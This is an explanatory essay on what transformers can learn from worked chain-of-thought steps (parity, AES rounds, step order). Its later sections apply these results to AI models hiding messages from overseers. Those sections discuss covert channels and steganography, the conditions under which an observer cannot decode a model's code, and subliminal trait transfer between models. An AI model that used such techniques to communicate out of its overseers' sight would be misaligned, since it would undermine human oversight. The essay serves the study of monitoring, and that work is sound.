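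*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a rule that produces one bit at a time by computing a weighted sum of the last d bits and writing 1 if the sum is at least zero. After T steps, the last bit is the answer. If the learner sees every bit, each one gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and a computer can solve a large set of these quickly. If the learner sees only the answer, the earlier bits are hidden and also depend on the unknown weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can then learn the rule.

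Training on worked steps can also reduce the number of examples needed. For some families of rules, that number grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, when the model learns from answers alone, but only with the logarithm of T when it learns from the steps too. For 1,000 steps, this reduces the factor from 1,000 to about 10.

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, including AES with a fixed key, there is a set of worked examples from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn it. But the theorem shows only that these examples exist, and someone has to know the steps of the calculation to write them.

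### Parity in one training step

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that worked steps let a transformer learn parity efficiently by gradient training. The task is to learn the parity of an unknown set of k bits out of d, which they broke into a tree of pairs. When k is eight, the first four steps each give the parity of two bits, the next two combine those results in pairs, and the last step combines the remaining two into the answer.

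Suppose one intermediate target is the parity of bits 2 and 5, and the training set has 10,000 random 64-bit examples. The parity of those two bits matches the target in all 10,000 examples, while the parity of any other pair matches in only about 5,000. There are only 2,016 pairs, so the correct one stands out clearly, and the gradient increases attention to those two positions. Without the intermediate steps, the network has to learn the final parity directly, and a partly correct set of bits predicts it no better than chance. For a parity of 32 bits, the network would have to find the right set among about 1.8 × 10^18.

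Kim and Suzuki showed that with somewhat more than d² examples, a single update of the weights is enough when d is large. The transformer in their proof is much simpler than a real one. It has one layer, its attention depends only on position, and its feed-forward step already turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which bits to combine. The favourable bound that Lintilhac and Shaikh derived for written steps covers the parity of all the bits, which requires no such search.

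Kim and Suzuki trained the network on 100,000 examples with 64-bit inputs. For a parity of 32 bits, training on answers alone failed completely. Training on the steps also failed when the network had to build each step on its own earlier, often wrong, results. Training on the steps succeeded when the network was given the correct earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing. It also succeeded without teacher forcing when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

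### One round of AES

AES has a similar structure, because each round combines a few simple operations. A block has 16 bytes, which we can number from 0 to 15. After one round, byte 0 is

y(0) = 2·S(x(0)) ⊕ 3·S(x(5)) ⊕ S(x(10)) ⊕ S(x(15)) ⊕ k(0)

Here S is the 256-entry AES table, k(0) is a byte of the round key, and ⊕ is XOR. The multiplications by 2 and 3 follow special rules that keep the result within one byte. The other 15 bytes have the same form, and each depends on four input bytes.

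Suppose the four input bytes are 25, 244, 141 and 8, and the key byte is 160. The calculation goes as follows:

| Input byte | After the table | After multiplying | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 212 | 179 | 10110011 |
| 244 | 191 | 218 | 11011010 |
| 141 | 93 | 93 | 01011101 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 00110000 |

Combining the last column with XOR gives 00000100, or 4. XOR with the key byte, 10100000, gives 10100100, so the output byte is 164.

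A network trained only on the round's inputs and outputs has to learn a function of four bytes, which have about 4.3 billion combinations. If the training data also shows the values after the table lookup, the task splits into two much easier ones. The first is to learn the table, which has only 256 entries, so a few thousand random blocks contain each of them many times. The second is to compute each output bit, which is the parity of five or seven bits, flipped if a key bit is 1. If the training data also shows this parity worked out two bits at a time, the network only has to find the right pair of bits among 8,128 at each step.

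The same approach works for all ten rounds, because each round's output is the next round's input. Writing down the block after every table lookup and every key addition takes about 340 bytes. *Position* (2025) states the general principle that a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training data for each of the simple functions that make up the larger function.

Training a model on worked AES steps wouldn't break the cipher, because the steps reveal the key. AES starts by XORing the message with the key. If the first message byte is 50 and the next recorded value is 25, then the first key byte is 50 ⊕ 25 = 43. One worked example reveals all 16 key bytes the same way. An eavesdropper couldn't produce this training data, because doing so requires the key.

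The prediction that a transformer could learn AES from these steps is based on counting, not on a training run. Kim and Suzuki's theorem and experiments cover only parity. The closest evidence from a real cipher is that Xiao and colleagues' networks succeeded on a single round of DES.

### Steps in a consistent format and a good order

Correct steps don't help if the learner can't find a pattern in them. Joshi and colleagues (2026) considered training data from two sources that always reach the same answers by different steps. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a mixture of the two can be as hard to learn from as answers alone, even though each source is easy to learn from separately. This can happen even if every example is labeled with its source, because the learner can't tell from a new problem which source's method will work on it. The proof is about worst cases,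 and for a cipher the problem is easy to avoid by generating all the worked examples with one program.

The order of the steps also matters. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, trained small transformers to write sequences in which each number depends on the one before it. In one task, each number is the square of the previous number plus the square of an input, wrapping round at a fixed value. Networks that wrote 20-number sequences from first to last got 100 percent of them entirely right, compared with 0.1 percent for networks that wrote them from last to first, because the first number those networks had to write depended on the entire calculation.

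A person who doesn't know the best order can search for it. Sato and colleagues trained a network briefly on a mixture of many orders and kept the orders on which its error fell fastest. For 13 numbers, this method found the right order among more than six billion possibilities. For multiplying numbers of up to ten digits, it recovered the known best order, which is to write the last digit of the answer first, and raised accuracy from 9.7 to 98.2 percent.

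Decoding an autokey cipher from last to first would also put the hardest step at the start, because the final letter needs the long alternating sum. Each earlier letter then takes only one subtraction. For LETTER, the E before the final R is V − R. Sato and colleagues' tasks are harder to reverse because operations such as squaring lose information, so one number doesn't determine the number before it.

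### Moving the steps into the weights

Once a model has learned from written steps, further training can sometimes teach it to reach the answer without writing them, as Bai and colleagues showed for four-digit multiplication. The argument from pseudorandomness doesn't rule this out for AES, because the weights already reflect what the steps revealed about the key by the time the training data contains only inputs and outputs.

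Whether the steps fit in a model's layers depends on how many must happen one after another. The parity of 32 bits takes 31 pairwise combinations, but they form a tree with only five levels, and Kim and Suzuki's network could do each level in parallel. Writing out the steps for a single AES block takes about 340 bytes, but doing them internally takes only about twenty hidden layers, because each operation can process all 16 bytes of the block at once. An 80-layer model therefore has enough depth for one block, or for a long message in counter mode.

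Training may still fail to find a solution. Each deletion requires the network to compute more steps internally without losing those it has already absorbed, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem suggests that solutions for highly sensitive functions are easy to disturb.

Other ciphers need more layers than the model has. In cipher-block chaining, an 80-layer model that followed the chain block by block could encrypt only four blocks, or 64 bytes, before it had to write out an intermediate result. Learning to do the steps internally also doesn't raise the limit that He and colleagues proved for answers given in one pass.

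## What the limits imply for hidden communication by models

The limits on which codes models can learn matter because AI models might pass each other information that the people overseeing them can't read. If a model can compute only weak codes in its weights, an observer should be able to break them, though this depends on what the observer has to work with and what else the model can use. Some information also passes between models without any code.

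### The prisoners' problem

A covert channel is a way of passing information that an observer is not meant to notice or read. The standard example comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their messages and will put them both in solitary confinement if any turns out to be in code.

Simmons showed that a channel like this can exist inside a security measure. Suppose each message carries 20 extra bits that prove who sent it. If 8 of them carry a hidden message instead, leaving 12 bits of proof, a forger's chance of guessing the proof rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096, but the open message stays the same. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons adds that detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher it is built on.

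Encryption hides a message's content, while steganography hides that there is a secret message. A model that writes OHWWHU for LETTER has only encrypted the word, and the warden would immediately notice that the text contains a secret message.

### Secure steganography

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002; longer version 2009) formally defines secure steganography. Its definition starts from the sender's ordinary traffic, described by the probability of each possible next message given all the earlier ones. The traffic can include timing, since the times at which someone sends emails could carry a message even if the words didn't.

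The test is a game in which the warden gets a sealed box. One kind of box hides messages in normal-looking traffic using a random secret key. The other kind ignores its input and returns ordinary traffic of the same length. The warden chooses messages for the box to hide, studies what comes out, and guesses which kind of box it is. The warden knows the hiding method and the probabilities of ordinary traffic, but not the key. The warden's advantage is

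|Pr[guess "hidden" when the box hides messages] − Pr[guess "hidden" when it doesn't]|

For example, a warden who guesses "hidden" 53 percent of the time for the first kind of box and 50 percent for the second has an advantage of 0.03. The system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

In a 2009 paper, Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions exist, provided that the sender can sample from ordinary traffic. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe such functions exist. Hopper and colleagues warned that sampling is the weakest point in practice, because a human sender may be unable to produce independent alternatives to a message. A language model can do this more easily because it generates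 text by sampling.

The systems in the paper rely on pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method can learn from examples. Models might still be able to hide messages without learning such functions, because the proof that one-way functions are necessary uses hidden messages longer than the key. If Alice and Bob share a random secret as long as the message, as in a one-time pad, they don't need pseudorandom or one-way functions.

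The randomness of ordinary traffic also limits how much it can hide. If Alice's next message is always one of four equally likely sentences, it can hide at most two bits. Hiding more would change how often she sends each sentence, and a patient warden could detect that. A warden who is allowed to alter messages can also replace each one with an unrelated message, which destroys anything hidden in it. Postal censors in the Second World War did something similar when they deleted innocent-looking sentences at random.

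### An argument for reassurance

The case for thinking that an observer can read whatever models write in code has four premises:

1. Two models can communicate in a code only if both can compute it, one to write and the other to read.
2. Without programs or written steps, a model can compute only the codes that training has put into its weights.
3. Training can find only weak codes.
4. An observer can read messages in a weak code.

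Two models that communicate in an ordinary code must both compute it. But information can also pass from one model to another through training data, without either model encoding or decoding anything.

Training from examples isn't the only way to get a code into a model's weights. People have built networks that compute AES, and a compiler can turn small versions of the hash function Keccak into circuits. Someone who knows the key could also train a model on worked steps. The argument therefore applies better to a model that picks up a code by itself than to one that someone has deliberately given a code.

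If a network can learn a cipher from pairs of plain and encoded text, the cipher is weak in the sense that someone who sees enough pairs can predict its output. Someone who sees only encoded text may still be unable to read it. For example, a model can learn to apply a one-time pad given in its prompt, but nobody without the pad can read the result. The third premise is therefore more plausible for a fixed code stored entirely in the weights than for a general method that takes a new key each time.

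### How much text gives a substitution away

Even a simple letter substitution can be unreadable if the message is short enough. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon estimated how much text an observer needs before only one solution makes sense.

A letter substitution has 26! possible keys, so it takes log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits to specify one. A letter chosen at random carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits because the surrounding text makes it partly predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. It means that only about 2^(−3.2N) of all strings of N letters are sensible English. If an observer tries every key on a ciphertext of N letters, the number of wrong keys that happen to produce sensible English is roughly

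2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2N) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

The expected number of wrong keys that fit falls to one when N = 88.4/3.2, or about 27.6, so about 28 letters are enough to determine the key. Pommerening gives the same calculation in *Theoretical Security* and calls the result the unicity distance. The formula gives about 22 million wrong keys that fit with 20 letters, and about a one in a trillion chance of even one with 40 letters.

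The formula is only approximate. Many of those 22 million keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain, so they give the same solution, and the formula overestimates how many letters are needed. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes, corrects for this by counting only the 14 or so different letters in a 30-letter message, which reduces the relevant part of the key to 59.5 bits. With a slightly lower redundancy of 2.7 bits, the estimate becomes 22 letters. For a shift cipher, the formula's estimate of 1.5 letters is too low, since a reader who tries all 26 shifts usually needs about five letters to be sure.

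The results of *ALICE* are consistent with Shannon's estimate, since most of that network's errors were in texts shorter than about 30 characters. An observer can't decode a message of only a few letters. Four different cipher letters could stand for SEND, WAIT or any other word with four different letters, and more computing power won't help. But the sender loses this protection by continuing to use the same table, because ten such messages give the observer 40 letters to analyze.

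Larger substitution tables protect longer messages. A substitution on 50,000 tokens has a key of about 708,000 bits, and a token can't have more than log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits of redundancy. By Shannon's formula, an observer would need at least 45,000 tokens to recover the whole table, although they could work out the common tokens much sooner. This estimate assumes that the hidden message is ordinary language. A random password has no redundancy, so an observer can't recognise the right solution.

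Shannon's estimate gives the text length at which only one solution is left, but it doesn't measure how hard that solution is to find. If each character of English takes up one byte, it has about 6.5 bits of redundancy, so about 20 characters are enough to determine a 128-bit AES key, but no feasible search would find it. A small trained network solves a letter substitution in one forward pass, so the fourth premise holds for this cipher once the text is a few dozen letters long.

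### Training a decoder on the same pairs

There is a more general reason to expect that an observer can read a learned code, whatever its type. If the receiving model learned to decode by fine-tuning on pairs of plain and encoded texts, an observer with the same pairs and the same starting model can repeat the training and get an equally good decoder. For example, an observer with Fang and Marks's data could train a model that handles ROT13 using about as much compute as they did. The observer wouldn't need to know any cryptography, or even the encoding rule.

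This symmetry holds only if the observer has everything the receiver learned from. For instance, if the receiver trained on worked AES steps, those steps revealed the key. An observer with only the plain and encoded texts would have to break AES to find it. The symmetry also fails if the model learned a general method and gets its key later, because the observer can then learn only the method from the training data, not the key.

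The most important obstacle to decoding is that an observer may have only the encoded text, with no pairs of encoded and plain text to train on. The observer then has to use the redundancy of the language, as a codebreaker does. This works for simple substitutions but may not work for an arbitrary code that a model has learned. An observer may also lack the right tool, since general-purpose models such as GPT-5.1 can be poor at solving ciphers.

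Access to the models would help the observer a lot. Someone who controls the receiving model can use it as the decoder. Someone who can query the sending model can ask it to encode chosen texts to create new pairs, if the model cooperates. An observer with a model's weights can also examine its internal computations, as Fang and Marks did with their ROT13 model.

These methods are less certain for a code that develops during reinforcement learning, which may never involve a set of pairs. The observer could repeat the whole training run, but chance differences might lead to a different code. Looking inside the model might also help less, because its internal reasoning may not resemble English.

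Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* showed that two parties who have never shared a secret can in theory exchange hidden messages that no efficient observer can detect, even one who has watched from the beginning. This relies on computational hardness, and an observer with unlimited computing power could always detect the messages. A model would probably need to run a program to use a familiar public-key system such as RSA, because RSA's numbers are far larger than any that networks have learned to handle in modular exponentiation.

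### Programs, written steps and depth

The limits on what a model can compute internally don't apply when it can run programs. It can then encrypt a message with standard software, even if it can't learn to compute the cipher internally. Many models now work as agents with programming tools. For these models, the record of programs they ran is better evidence of what they could have encrypted than any test of what they can compute without tools.

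A model can also do more when it writes out intermediate steps, but an observer may be able to read them. Written steps therefore make the limits less reassuring mainly when the observer sees the final message but not the reasoning.

Limits that come from depth would change if developers built models differently. A model with ten times as many layers could encrypt about ten times as many chained AES blocks in one pass, and a model that repeats its layers would have no fixed limit. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

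A deeper model could compute more ciphers and would have more layers left for reasoning in a simple code. It still couldn't learn AES from plain and encoded texts, because that limit doesn't depend on the network's design.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Models can also pass on information without using a cipher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on these sequences. The student came to prefer owls too, although the training data contained nothing about animals.

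Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of this effect to a single steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal vectors. They calculated the teacher's vector as

v = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

where x is a request for numbers and h is the model's internal vector. Fine-tuning shifted the student's internal vectors in a closely matching direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the effect. When they instead added v to a model that had no trait prompt, students trained on its numbers did pick up the trait.

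Adding v changes a model's favourite animal and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers learns something close to v, and so acquires the preference too. The connection between v and the numbers is specific to each model. Adding OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote when it had the same trait. This explains why the preference generally transfers only when the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also attributes the transfer to structure that the two models share, and reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

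The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models it depends on low-rank fine-tuning and disappears when training can change all the weights freely. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, for example, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is unstable. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI hasn't published how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same restrictions apply there.

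Subliminal learning is a counterexample to the first premise, because it happens without any encoding by the teacher or decoding by the student. Shannon's estimate doesn't apply either, since the teacher's numbers contain no message to recover. In these experiments, the student picks up general tendencies rather than a sentence or a plan, and it doesn't pick up every tendency. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals. A steering vector couldn't make the original model prefer four of them, and the student didn't pick up those four preferences.

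The channel also falls short of secure steganography because it has no secret key. An observer who knew the teacher's weights and prompt could calculate how likely each sequence of numbers was with and without the trait and, given enough sequences, tell whether the teacher had it. A real observer probably wouldn't know the prompt, but could still train a copy of the starting model on the same data and test it for changes. Testing only for the teacher's trait could miss the change, however. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that numbers from a teacher with one trait, such as a favourite colour of emerald, can strengthen a different trait in the student more than they strengthen the teacher's own.
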